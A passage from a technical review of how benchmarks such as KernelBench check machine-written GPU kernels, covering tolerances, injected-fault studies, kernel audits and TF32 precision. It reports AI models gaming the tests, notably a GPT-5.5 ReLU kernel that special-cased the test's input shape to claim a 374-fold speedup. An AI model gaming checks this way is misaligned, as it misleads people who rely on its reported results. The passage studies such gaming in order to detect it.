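The same weakness appears in fused kernels. *Case Study* (2026), by Wafer, a start-up whose agent writes GPU code, describes a kernel that combined a matrix product, dropout and a softmax over 16,384 values. The kernel requested 256 bytes more on-chip memory than the AMD chip has. The driver software ran it anyway, and the kernel returned garbage with a claimed speedup of 104 times. The garbage output passed the test at a tolerance of 0.001 because the correct values were only about 0.00006.

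Wafer then added a test that runs a kernel several times and requires the outputs to be identical bit for bit. This catches garbage that changes between runs, but an all-zero kernel would pass. The test would also reject correct kernels whose order of addition varies between runs, such as FlashAttention's usual backward pass.

### Checks that follow the size of the output

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the absolute tolerance with two relative limits:

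‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖ < 0.02

max|output − reference| / max|reference| < 0.05

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all elements. An all-zero output gives a ratio of 1 in both lines, however small the correct values are. Both limits are necessary because if a kernel left just one of the 4,096 softmax rows at zero, the ratio of the norms would be about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which passes, but the ratio of the largest values would be close to 1, which fails.

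They also compare the share of the output that a kernel has written with the share of the reference that is nonzero, and they check properties of the operation, such as every softmax row adding up to 1. According to the study, the relative limits, the written share and the row sums would each catch both bad kernels. That seems wrong for the written share, since the chunked kernel must have filled its whole output for its rows to add up to 384. Row sums can also miss an error that shifts every value by one place, because the shift hardly changes them, but the ratio of the norms would then be about 0.39, far above the limit.

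All of these kernels were grossly wrong, and they passed with atol only because the correct outputs were so small. This is good evidence against using one absolute tolerance for outputs of every size, but it tells us little about subtle errors. A softmax kernel whose outputs were all 1% too high would pass the relative limits too, and we can't tell from problem 23 whether that error would affect training.

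### A textbook matrix product that fails

The same absolute tolerance can also be too strict. *MKEvolve* (2026) compared correct FP32 kernels on a GPU with a CPU reference and found largest errors ranging from about 4 × 10^-9 for softmax to 0.001 for convolution, an operation common in image networks. An atol of 0.0001 is therefore about 25,000 times the largest softmax error but only a tenth of the largest convolution error. The proportional part of the rule adds tolerance when outputs are large, but not always enough to make up the difference.

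Martínez and Sorensen gave KernelBench a textbook matrix kernel for problem 4, which multiplies a matrix by a vector. Each output is the sum of about a million products, which the kernel added from left to right. KernelBench rejected the kernel with a largest difference of 53.5.

They describe this as an error on outputs of order one, but that cannot be right if the inputs are uniform in [0, 1), as in KernelBench's other tasks. The average product is then 0.25 and the sum about 262,000. An error of 53.5 is about 0.02% of that, twice what the tolerance allows.

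They then switched to Kahan's compensated summation, which stores the rounding error from each addition in a second number. Suppose the running total is 200,000, where FP32 values are about 0.016 apart, and the next product is 0.005. The addition leaves the total unchanged, so an ordinary kernel loses the 0.005, while Kahan's method adds it to the next product. If that product is also 0.005, the combined 0.010 raises the total by one step, and the method carries forward the difference. With this change alone, the largest difference from PyTorch fell to about 0.03, roughly the gap between neighbouring FP32 values near 262,000.

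Martínez and Sorensen count the rejection as a false alarm because both kernels compute the same function and differ only in rounding. They add that it isn't obvious in advance which result is more accurate. But their experiment suggests that most of the error was in the textbook kernel, since compensated summation is very accurate and agrees with PyTorch.

That error is also biased. Products of two random numbers in [0, 1) are more often small than large, so a large running total loses more by rounding small products away than it gains by rounding others up. A rough calculation gives an average loss of about 40, most of the observed 53.5. Whether KernelBench was right to reject the kernel depends on how much accuracy the task requires, which KernelBench specifies only through the tolerance.

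*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter retest of the benchmark, argues that a tolerance of 0.0001 suits two PyTorch programs that add in the same order but is too strict for kernels that add in a different valid order, so it uses 0.001. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 99% of Level 1 tasks at 0.001 and 83% at 0.0001. The kernels were the same in both cases, but the reported speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x under the stricter tolerance because the average excluded kernels that failed.

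### TF32, a different numerical contract

Some rejections have a cause other than a different order of addition. Martínez and Sorensen tested five generated matrix kernels in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. All five failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001, and the smallest tolerances they could pass ranged from 0.00073 to 0.00092. The cause was TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a mode for matrix products on NVIDIA chips since the Ampere generation.

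Despite its name, TF32 uses only 19 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and ten for the stored significand. It has the range of FP32 but only about the precision of FP16. The chip reads FP32 inputs, shortens each to TF32, multiplies them and adds the products in an FP32 accumulator. For example, 0.1 becomes about 0.09998, so the product of 0.1 and 0.1 is about 0.009995 instead of 0.01. The lower precision makes the multiplication much faster.

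Triton's matrix instruction uses TF32 by default when the inputs are FP32. When Martínez and Sorensen changed only this setting to request full FP32 multiplication, all five kernels passed.

They call this a difference of numerical contract, meaning that both versions implement the same matrix product correctly but under different precision plans. PyTorch has a similar option, so somebody could switch the reference to TF32 too. KernelBench's task specifies the input format but not the precision of the multiplication, so the expected precision depends on the reference's default setting. NVIDIA's benchmark team, by contrast, treated an agent's use of FP16 on an FP32 problem as reward hacking, although FP16 has the same number of significant digits as TF32. Without a stated precision plan, it is hard to say which of these is legitimate.

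The TF32 results also have a small bias. According to PyTorch's documentation, the hardware reads only the first ten stored bits of each significand. If it drops the rest, every shortened number moves towards zero. For uniform inputs in [0, 1), this makes a long sum of products about 0.065% too small on average, which is consistent with the tolerances the five kernels needed. If the errors had fallen in both directions, many would have cancelled, and much smaller tolerances would have been enough. So *KernelBench-Verified*'s tolerance of 0.001, which is reasonable for reordered sums, also accepts a consistent bias in every output.

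This bias appears to be harmless for most networks, which PyTorch's documentation says converge the same way with TF32 as with FP32. But MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for users of a medical-imaging library, warns that some users still see a significant effect on their applications. By default PyTorch uses TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix products, so KernelBench's reference for a convolution can be less precise than the kernel it tests.

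## Ten thousand injected faults and the ones KernelBench misses

The softmax task shows that KernelBench can pass a badly wrong kernel, but one task can't show how often that happens. Mutation analysis, which software engineers have used since the 1970s, counts how many deliberate faults a set of tests catches. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. The share of copies that fail measures how good the tests are.

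Du and colleagues applied this to KernelBench's correctness check and released the results as a dataset, KernelBench-M. They needed source code to alter, but many of PyTorch's kernels come from closed NVIDIA libraries, so they had a language model write a version of each task in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. They kept only the versions that matched KernelBench's reference, which left correct code for 188 tasks from Levels 1 and 2. They then applied 124 rewriting rules wherever a rule fitted, producing 10,303 faulty copies. Compiling one copy in the usual way takes about 200 seconds, or more than three weeks for the whole set, so they used a faster compiler that took 84 milliseconds per copy.

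### Which faults count

Of the 10,303 copies, 1,594 did not compile and 456 were duplicates or behaved exactly like the original, which left 8,253. Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they had a witness, a specific input on which the faulty copy fails the check and the correct version passes. They found witnesses for 7,384 faults and set the other 869 aside.

Without this requirement, the count would include changes that no input can expose. Some are harmless, such as a rule that consistently swaps two block indices, which changes which part of the chip does each share of the work but not the result. Others are real faults that don't affect the output, such as a write past the end of an array into unused memory. Comparing outputs cannot catch either kind, so including them would lower every check's score without showing which check is better.

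KernelBench's check, with five random inputs and both atol and rtol set to 0.01, missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faults, or 16.9%. If all 869 faults without a witness were real and counted as missed, the miss rate would be 25.7%.

### Precision faults escape most often

| Family | Example | Faults counted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | + becomes − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | wrong stride between rows | 749 | 14.4% |
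| Semantic | minimum instead of maximum | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | loop stops one element early | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | missing barrier | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | FP16 accumulator | 271 | 78.6% |

(The families add up to 7,362, slightly below the total, and the study doesn't explain the difference.)

Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because a wrong sign changes nearly every output. Boundary faults often go undetected because KernelBench's input sizes tend to be multiples of a kernel's block size, so the code for leftover elements never runs. A missing barrier causes errors only if some threads get ahead of others, which may not happen in a short test.

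The overall miss rate of 16.9% depends heavily on the mix of faults. Three rules that swap arithmetic signs produced 3,131 of the counted faults because such signs are common in source code. A real programmer or language model would make mistakes in different proportions. The miss rate also varies by task, with a median of 10% but 40% to 73% for some transposed convolutions and long sums.

The precision rules make the arithmetic less accurate. Some declare an accumulator as FP16 instead of FP32. Some remove a stabilizer, such as softmax's subtraction of the largest input or the ε in a normalization. Others use fast approximations of division and the exponential, or change a digit in a constant.

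This family has only 271 faults, and 183 of them come from a single rule that rounds a value to FP16 just before storing it. The check missed 169 of those 183. It missed about half of the other 88 precision faults, which is still far worse than for any other family. But the family's overall miss rate of 78.6% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends so heavily on one rule.

Rounding to FP16 normally changes a number by at most 0.05%, which a 1% tolerance always accepts. An input therefore exposes a fault injected by the FP16 rule only if it produces a value above 65,504, which FP16 turns into infinity, or if a later step magnifies the rounding error. KernelBench's small random inputs rarely cause either.

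More importantly, the count excludes small persistent errors, which might add up over a training run. One rule makes every output of a matrix product wrong by about 0.01%. No input can expose that error at a tolerance of 1%, so the fault does not count as missed. The 78.6% therefore covers only precision faults that some input can push past the tolerance.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, found a similar pattern with a separate set of faults. They made 1,646 faulty copies of machine-written CUDA kernels for 90 tasks and tested them, also with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01. The check missed 77 of the 616 faults known to change a kernel's behavior, or 12.5%. It missed about 11% of the faults in arithmetic and thread handling, but 10 of 23 in numerical behavior, such as lower-precision accumulators. The researchers could neither expose another 450 faults nor show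 them to be harmless. If all 450 change behavior, the check missed about half of the faults it should have caught.

### Outputs too small and inputs too harsh

Du and colleagues measured two limits that explain much of what the check misses. The first is the absolute tolerance, which hides larger relative errors as outputs shrink. Softmax turns its inputs into shares that sum to 1, so the shares tend to be smaller when there are more inputs. For a softmax over 64 numbers, the largest relative error the check accepts is 39%. For the 393,216 numbers in KernelBench's task, it is about 2,500 times the correct value. Log-softmax, which returns the logarithms of these shares, has almost the same code, but its outputs have magnitudes around 10. The tolerance hid 28 faults in softmax and only 9 in log-softmax.

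Testing with larger and more varied numbers could catch more faults, but if the numbers are too large, correct kernels fail too. Du and colleagues compared two correct FP32 kernels that added up 4,096 terms in different orders. When the inputs had mixed signs and were more than about 300 times their normal size, the kernels' results differed by more than the tolerance.

A correct kernel can fail the test when it sums large terms of mixed sign. Suppose it adds 4,096 terms with a typical size of 300 and random signs. The running total typically reaches about 300 × √4,096, or 19,200, where neighbouring FP32 values are about 0.002 apart, and the rounding errors build up to about 0.02. If the positive and negative terms happen to cancel and the total ends near zero, the tolerance allows an error of only 0.01, so the kernel fails. If all the terms are positive, the total is about 1.2 million and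 the tolerance allows about 12,000, so the rounding errors don't matter. Large inputs are therefore safe when they have the same sign, and Du and colleagues used such inputs in their own tests.

Li and colleagues ran into the same problem with inputs close to the largest FP32 value. Their full set of tests flagged 7 of 16 kernels that were supposed to be correct. They didn't save the outputs, so they couldn't tell whether any of those kernels had a real fault.

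### Two references that fail their own check

Du and colleagues repeated the experiment on 48 of the 50 complete networks in KernelBench's Level 3. The check missed at least 17.3% of the faults with witnesses, about the same as for single operations. But they searched less thoroughly for witnesses here, and 43% of all distinct faulty copies passed the check.

The share varied widely between networks. In VGG-19, an image network that is a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the faulty copies passed, compared with only 11% in ResNet-18, which has normalization and branches. Du and colleagues think that long chains without normalization mask faults in earlier layers. *KernelBench-Verified* suggests another possible cause. Its test for tasks whose outputs never change also flagged deep untrained networks whose outputs barely varied with the input, and a fault in an early layer of such a network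 would hardly affect the output.

Du and colleagues left out the other two networks because the official references were too inaccurate. One, a version of Mamba2, takes exponentials of running sums of random parameters, and its outputs reach 10^20. The researchers ran the reference in both FP32 and FP64 and found 352 elements where the two outputs differed by more than KernelBench's tolerance. The other, a U-Net that feeds softmax outputs into batch normalization, had 9,379 such elements and a largest difference of 0.74.

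Du and colleagues conclude that no FP32 kernel can get a meaningful verdict on these tasks. A kernel that copied PyTorch's operations in the same order could still pass, while a more accurate one could fail. So a pass on either task mostly shows that a kernel rounds the way PyTorch does.

### KernelBench-Verified changes the inputs and the tolerance

Researchers at Meta and Stanford built KernelBench-Verified to catch kernels that exploit KernelBench's inputs. It multiplies each random input by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1, and a kernel has to pass all four versions. The tolerance for FP32 is 0.001.

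Negative inputs exposed a ReLU kernel, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that checked whether its input had the exact shape used in KernelBench's test. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers, and scored a 374-fold speedup. For any other shape, it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

Scaling the inputs also exposed a numerical fault. GPT-5.5 fused several operations into one kernel and computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This saves a pass over the data but can lose most of the significant digits when the two terms are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, 0.236 on inputs three times as large, and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size. Across seven language models, 35 of the 250 tasks had at least one previously accepted kernel that was rejected after testing on the four sets of inputs.

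Some wrong kernels still passed. In a task that averages a loss over about a billion elements, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that matched each prediction with the wrong target. The average hardly changed because the predictions and targets were both random, and rescaling the inputs did not expose the error.

Du and colleagues tested these repairs on their injected faults, including those in the complete networks. The share of faults detected rose by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. They point out that KernelBench-Verified never changes the shape of an input, so it still can't detect faults in the code for leftover elements. Its developers fixed the shapes on purpose, because fitting a kernel to one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. For example, a kernel can process exactly 64 channels in a loop that the compiler unrolls completely.

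Du and colleagues treat a tolerance of 0.001 as a tightening of KernelBench's original 0.01, while *KernelBench-Verified* presents it as a relaxation of the newer 0.0001. The gain of 4.5 points is therefore relative to the original tolerance. Adopting 0.001 today would make the FP32 check ten times looser, so the check would presumably miss more faults. Because the current check is tighter, it probably misses fewer than 16.9% of faults, but Du and colleagues give no figure for 0.0001.

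The case for a tolerance of 0.001 rests on the rule that rounding error grows with √N·u, where N is the number of terms and u is the unit roundoff. For sums of a million terms, the developers calculate an error of about 0.00012, and they estimate that it could reach 0.0006 over a chain of operations. But they use 1.19 × 10^-7 for the unit roundoff of FP32, which is twice the correct value. The corrected error for a single sum is about 0.00006, which is below 0.0001. Their conclusion may still hold for chained operations and for kernels that add from left to right. The textbook matrix-vector kernel that KernelBench rejected was off by 0.02%, which would fail at a tolerance of 0.0001 and pass at 0.001.

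Li and colleagues tested real machine-written kernels instead of injected faults, and there the choice of inputs seemed to matter more. At an FP32 tolerance of 0.0001, testing with five random inputs rejected 177 of 838 published kernels. Using 32 inputs of the same kind raised that to only 179, while drawing the 32 inputs from eight different distributions raised it to 289. The varied inputs raised no false alarms on a separate set of 16 correct kernels. On a subset of 668 kernels, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 with the same five random inputs raised rejections from 109 to 160.

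### Fuzzing and hand-written bugs

A fuzzer generates many random inputs of different kinds to try to trigger faults. Du and colleagues tested one they reconstructed from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, whose input values spanned six orders of magnitude. It caught 86.2% of the faults but also rejected correct kernels 107 times, because its largest inputs exceeded the limit described above.

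Those false alarms are good evidence against using very large inputs of mixed sign, but weaker evidence about the original fuzzer. Du and colleagues worked from the paper because they believed the code was unavailable, although the paper links to public repositories. According to *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), the fuzzer draws values between −10 and 10 by default. It raised no false alarms with those values.

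The fuzzer kept its perfect score on the nine faulty kernels on five types of GPU and when a tenth bug was added. But Sarkar wrote the bugs by hand, modelling them on mistakes such as leaving out a square root in RMSNorm. None came from a language model's output, so the result doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

The bugs also seem too easy to catch to distinguish a good check from a weak one. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that a fixed-shape check like KernelBench's passes all nine of the original bugs. That is surprising, since one of them omits a factor of 0.5 from the activation function GELU and so doubles every output. When Li and colleagues adapted eleven testing methods to the full set, every method, including one that used five random inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, caught all ten bugs.

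Sarkar's comparison of seven ways to generate inputs for the same kernels is more informative. Short, awkward lengths of 1, 3 and 7 exposed the bugs in 78% of runs and raised no false alarms. Lengths of 128, 256 and 512 exposed them in 64% of runs and never caught two softmax bugs that mishandle the end of a row. Extreme values, including infinities and NaN (the code for an undefined result), raised detection to 99% but also caused 94% of runs with correct kernels to fail. Most of these false alarms came from how the checker handled NaN, not from rounding. It rejected any output that contained NaN, even when the reference did too. This would be easy to fix.

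### Two well-chosen inputs

Du and colleagues had recorded which inputs exposed which faults, so for each task they could pick the input that caught the most faults, then the one that caught the most of those remaining, and so on. Two inputs chosen this way caught 98.0% of the faults and five caught all the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random inputs.

The best pair usually combined one ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input is necessary because a wrong index into an input that is mostly zeros often reads another zero, which can hide the fault. Ninety faults showed up only on ordinary random inputs.

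Scoring inputs on the same faults used to choose them overstates how many faults they catch. Du and colleagues therefore also chose inputs using half of each task's faults and scored them on the other half. Two chosen inputs caught 94.8% of the faults in that other half, compared with 82.9% for five random inputs. But both halves came from applying the same rules to the same code, so this doesn't show how well the chosen inputs would catch a new kind of fault.

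A language model wrote the targeted inputs, and the share of faults they caught depended heavily on the information it was given. Of 1,154 faults that the official inputs missed, the reconstructed fuzzer caught 21.6%. A model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs caught 42.9%. A model given a description of the fault families and the safe range of input sizes caught 61.0%, although it also had more attempts. The rate was lower, at 57.3%, when a model was shown some of the altered code instead, apparently because it concentrated on those examples.

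All the faults came from changes to fairly simple CUDA code. Fast kernels often use the GPU's special matrix units or load the next block of data while processing the current one, and the rules cannot inject faults into such code. To see whether real mistakes looked similar, Du and colleagues asked a language model to write optimized kernels for 60 tasks. Of the three that were wrong, one did not compile, one crashed because it loaded data without checking the boundary, and one returned wrong values from a fused matrix product and normalization. The last two fit the fault families, but two errors are too few to show how common each family is in practice.

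## An audit of 2,638 machine-written kernels that had passed their tests

Injected faults show what a check can miss, but not how many of the kernels it has passed are wrong. To find out, Shah and Shrestha tested a public collection of kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Liu, Xu and colleagues built the collection to teach smaller models to write kernels (*Dr. Kernel*, 2026), so any faulty kernel in it is also a training example. GPT-5 received a PyTorch module and had five turns to replace it with Triton code. After each turn, a test system ran the code and reported any errors, or the speed if the output matched PyTorch's.

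The collection has no column for correctness, but it does record speedups. Liu and colleagues' system measures speed only on kernels that pass its correctness test, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if its recorded speedup was above zero. This inference is reasonable but imperfect. When they ran a copy of KernelBench's original check on the final set, with a tolerance of 0.01, it rejected 166 kernels, or 6.3%.

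Shah and Shrestha chose to audit seven kinds of operation, including matrix products, softmax and normalization. They found 3,134 kernels that perform one of these operations among the 8,920 in the collection. They dropped 164 without a recorded speedup, 51 that take no floating-point input, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, which left 2,638.

### Twelve checks

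Each check tests one property that a correct kernel should have, using the original PyTorch module in FP32 as the reference. For a test in FP16 or BF16, the reference rounds its inputs to that format once and then computes in FP32.

| A correct kernel should... | Kernels that failed | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| return NaN and infinity exactly where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| match the reference on random and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
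| work at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| keep an FP32 running total when inputs are FP16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| stay within a rounding limit for reordered sums | 351 | 13.7% |
| be correct in FP16 and BF16 as well as FP32 | 287 | 11.3% |
| treat the tiniest (subnormal) numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| handle an input built to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| return identical bits in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
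| leave its output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| compute correct gradients | not tested | |
| fit the chip's registers and memory | not tested | |

The last two checks could not run because the collection contains only forward kernels and no compilation data. The audit therefore doesn't show how often machine-written backward kernels are wrong.

### The limit for reordered sums

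A kernel may add its terms in any sensible order, so this check needs a tolerance that grows with the length of the sum. Shah and Shrestha use

atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

where N is the number of terms, ε is the relative precision of the format, and the scale reflects the size of the values. The square root again assumes that rounding errors mostly cancel. For 4,096 terms in FP32, the limit is about 0.00003 times the scale if ε is 2^-23, twice the unit roundoff. That agrees with the threshold of 0.000031 that they report.

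In the audit's calibration, a correct kernel's error was about 110 times smaller than this threshold, and a wrong kernel's error was about 76 times larger than the threshold. The 351 kernels that failed are therefore unlikely to have failed just because they added numbers in an unusual order. But an FP32 kernel whose outputs were all 0.002% too large would pass.

The limit also becomes loose for very long sums. For a million terms, it allows an error of about 0.05%, so the textbook matrix-vector kernel that KernelBench rejected for an error of 0.02% would pass here.

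### Finding an FP16 accumulator

A kernel can declare its running total in the same format as its inputs. If the inputs are FP16, the total is also FP16 and loses digits with every addition. The kernel is accurate on FP32 inputs, so a benchmark that supplies only FP32 inputs will never reveal the problem.

Shah and Shrestha's check feeds the kernel FP16 inputs and fails it if the error exceeds 2%. A kernel that accumulates in FP32 passes however long the sum is. In the calibration, a kernel that accumulates in FP16 crossed the threshold once the sum had 2,048 terms, with an error of 3.5%. This roughly matches the theoretical estimate of √N times the unit roundoff of FP16, which is 2.2% for N = 2,048 terms. For 128 terms the estimate is 0.6%, so a kernel that accumulates in FP16 could pass if the test used only short sums.

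The check failed 352 kernels. It measures error in the output and doesn't inspect the accumulator, so some of these kernels may have produced errors in FP16 for other reasons.

Li and colleagues describe a matrix kernel that fits the pattern. It agreed with the reference on 32 ordinary FP32 inputs, but when it was tested in FP16 with boundary values, 723,115 output elements fell outside the tolerance, by as much as 1.0. The kernel accumulates in the format of its inputs, which would explain the errors, although the researchers did not repair the kernel to confirm this. When they passed its output through a small extra layer, the final result fell within the tolerance, so a test of a whole network could miss an error that is obvious in the kernel's own output.

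### What the headline figures count

Shah and Shrestha report that 62.1% of the kernels (1,639) have at least one violation and that 39.5% (1,043) are broken in a way that no tolerance can excuse. None of the precision checks contributes to the 39.5%. That figure combines five kinds of failure:

- 868 kernels mishandled NaN or infinity.
- 126 gave different bits on different runs.
- 62 did not run.
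- 25 reused the same memory for successive outputs.
- 16 caused a GPU error.

Some kernels failed in more than one way. One of the kernels that reused memory, a matrix product, had a recorded speedup of 4.04 times. It was fast because it skipped allocating new memory, so a second call would overwrite the first call's result.

Without the check on NaN and infinity, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Of these, 62 did not run, and Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some may have failed because of the compiler or other tools. Excluding those 62 leaves about 6.5%. Most of the remaining kernels gave different bits on different runs. This is often harmless, and FlashAttention's usual backward pass does it too, so a check that uses no tolerance can still reject a good kernel.

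The wider figure of 62.1% depends less on the check for NaN and infinity, falling to 42.9% without it. Shah and Shrestha are less clear about which other checks the figure includes. They set aside three as not essential to the result: the accumulator check, the input built to expose a bad order of addition, and the check on the output's device. But they also test how far the 62.1% falls when the accumulator check is removed, so failures of that check apparently counted toward it.

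In that test, Shah and Shrestha removed four checks together: reordered sums, FP16 and BF16 accuracy, the accumulator, and subnormal numbers. The violation rate fell from 62.1% to 54.7%, so only about 195 kernels failed solely on one or more of these four. Most kernels with poor arithmetic also had a cruder fault. The remaining checks still include a comparison of values on random and extreme inputs, which has a threshold too, so Shah and Shrestha aren't quite right to describe the 54.7% as beyond any argument about tolerance.

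### Is it a fault to replace NaN with a number?

NaN and infinity usually mean that a computation has gone wrong, for example by dividing by zero or exceeding the largest value the number format can hold. PyTorch normally passes them on to later operations, but a rewritten kernel can lose them by accident. For instance, PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN for a NaN input, while a ReLU written as max(x, 0) returns 0 if the chip's maximum instruction ignores NaNs, as many do.

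The check scatters NaNs and infinities through the input. Shah and Shrestha concede that a kernel's author may never have intended to support such inputs. But they argue that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a specific PyTorch module, so if the module returns NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the behavior has changed, even if some would consider it an improvement.

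Li and colleagues found a normalization kernel that adds 10^-12 to the norm before dividing, while the PyTorch reference divides by the norm alone. On extremely small inputs the two return infinities in different places, and many engineers would prefer the version with the constant. The audit's checks come from a scheme called Kernel Contracts. According to Ashiba, a research site that describes the scheme, a contract includes a precondition on the inputs. A task that supplies only PyTorch code and an input generator has no written precondition, so it doesn't specify whether NaN is a permitted input.

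For training, though, Shah and Shrestha's position seems right. Software for FP16 training commonly checks the gradients for NaNs and infinities and skips the update when it finds one, so a kernel that hides them disables this safeguard. When Shah and Shrestha trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on heart recordings, a parameter drifted until the model's internal state grew at every time step, and the run produced a NaN near step 250. They found the mistake because their kernels passed the NaN on.

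It is less clear how often this matters in practice, because a kernel that mishandles NaNs does no harm until one appears. Li and colleagues used only finite inputs, so any NaN or infinity had to arise during the computation. Of 548 kernels that passed five random inputs, 136 failed on more varied FP32 inputs. Of those, 95 failed only because ordinary values were outside the tolerance, 30 only because NaNs or infinities were in the wrong places, and 11 for both reasons. So 41 of the 548 kernels (7.5%) had a mismatch in NaNs or infinities, compared with 34.2% in Shah and Shrestha's audit. The kernels came from different collections, but the gap suggests that many of the 868 failures would never show up on finite inputs.

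Shah and Shrestha also audited 213 CUDA kernels from a collection by the company Sakana AI. All of them failed at least one check, mainly because they support only FP32. 43 (20.2%) also failed for reasons other than precision, 37 of them because they did not work at another shape. None of those failures involved NaN or infinity, and only one kernel returned wrong values. The fault behind most of the 39.5% may therefore be common in GPT-5's Triton code but not in machine-written kernels generally.

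### Are the checks too strict?

A verifier that rejects most of the kernels it tests may be too strict. To rule this out, Shah and Shrestha ran it on seven kernels of their own, and all seven passed. But they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, so only one was an independent test. The check on other shapes applied to just one of the seven. A second kernel, which lacked a test for mismatched dimensions, had originally failed that check, and they then added the test to both the kernel and its reference.

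They also added errors of known size to correct outputs to find where each check began to fail. Most thresholds were far above the error of a correct kernel and far below that of a wrong one. The exception was the input built to expose a bad order of addition, where a real error was only 1.2 times the threshold. These margins are good evidence that ordinary rounding did not cause the failures. They don't apply to the NaN check, which has no threshold.

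They traced by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted and theirs rejected. They judged 16 to be broken, 8 to be wrong only under a strict tolerance and 7 to be outside the scope of the audit. One of the 16 was an RMSNorm that returned NaN for an input of 10^6. FP32 can hold the square of that number but FP16 can't, so the kernel probably converted something to FP16. The kernel had passed KernelBench's check at tolerances of both 0.01 and 0.0001. The sample covers every kind of failure but doesn't represent the whole set, so 16 out of 31 is not an estimate of the share of rejections that were justified. The judgments also followed the verifier's own definitions, so they can't settle whether a lost NaN is a fault.

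### Inputs or tolerance?

Shah and Shrestha conclude that the standard check fails mainly because of what it tests, and only secondarily because of where its threshold is set. In their audit, 1,487 kernels passed KernelBench's check and failed theirs, while only 14 did the reverse. They argue that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions. This seems backwards, because if a check only tightens the tolerance, every kernel it passes also passes the looser check, and all the disagreement goes one way.

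Their other evidence is better. Tightening KernelBench's FP32 tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the 1,487 disagreements only to 1,263. This is partly true by construction, since 958 of the 1,487 failed a check such as the one on NaN, which no tolerance could replace. But Li and colleagues' 95 kernels point the same way without that complication. Those kernels passed five random inputs at a tolerance of 0.0001 and failed at the same tolerance when the inputs varied more. (Some may be false alarms, because the same tests also flagged several kernels that were supposed to be correct.)

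For drifted arithmetic, it is harder to tell whether a missed fault is due to the tolerance or to the test's number format and sum length. An FP16 accumulator with an error of 3.5% would fail even at KernelBench's loosest tolerance, so a benchmark that misses it has used the wrong format or summed too few terms. With 128 terms the error is around 0.6%, and whether the kernel passes depends on the tolerance. Most of the precision faults that KernelBench missed in Du and colleagues' experiment were of this smaller kind, and the all-zero softmax output passed only because of the absolute tolerance.

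### No documented damage to a training run

There appears to be no documented case of a machine-written kernel that passed its benchmark and then damaged a training run. This is only weak reassurance, because most of the kernels in these studies compute forward passes, and few developers have described training a large model with machine-written code. Developers would also have little reason to suspect such a kernel if it made their model slightly worse.

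Benchmarks do include some backward kernels, which make up 46 of the 235 problems in NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues calibrated its tolerances from repeated runs of the reference, which measure how much the reference varies but not how much error a training run can tolerate. A submission passes if its output matches the reference's, without being used to train a network.

Shah and Shrestha did train models with a backward kernel, but they wrote it by hand. It computes gradients for a family of models that includes Mamba2. Its largest relative error against a 64-bit calculation was 0.33% in most configurations and 0.52% in the widest, slightly above their limit of 0.5%. Four of the five models trained successfully in 300 steps. The fifth, plain linear attention, reached their target only on shorter sequences and after 4,000 steps. The kernel and its reference agreed throughout,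 so the kernel's arithmetic did not cause the difficulty. These runs show that a model can train for a few hundred steps on gradients with errors of this size, but that is too few steps to reveal an error that builds up slowly.

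## GPT-2 training that collapses under BF16 attention

Rounding error in a widely used, human-written kernel has ruined training runs. For over two years, users of nanoGPT, a small program for training copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, reported that the loss exploded after several thousand steps when they used FlashAttention in BF16. Switching to standard attention or FP32 prevented this but slowed training. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such failure to rounding errors of less than half a percent that tended to have the same sign.

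### What the backward pass reuses

Attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) collect information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key gives a score, softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If the matrices Q, K and V hold one row per token, then

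S = αQKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

where α is a scaling constant. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side.

S and P have a row and a column for every token, so a text of 1,024 tokens needs about a million weights per head. FlashAttention avoids storing either matrix in full. It works through the keys and values in blocks (tiling) and keeps the highest score so far and a running sum of the exponentials for each row. At the end it stores only O and one number per row, which the backward pass can use to recompute P block by block.

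Let dX stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to any matrix X. The backward kernel receives dO and computes

dV = PᵀdO, dP = dO Vᵀ

δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O)

dS = P ∘ (dP − δ)

dQ = α dS K, dK = α dSᵀQ

Here ∘ is element-by-element multiplication and rowsum adds up each row, so δ has one number per token. The kernel subtracts that number from every element in the token's row of dP.

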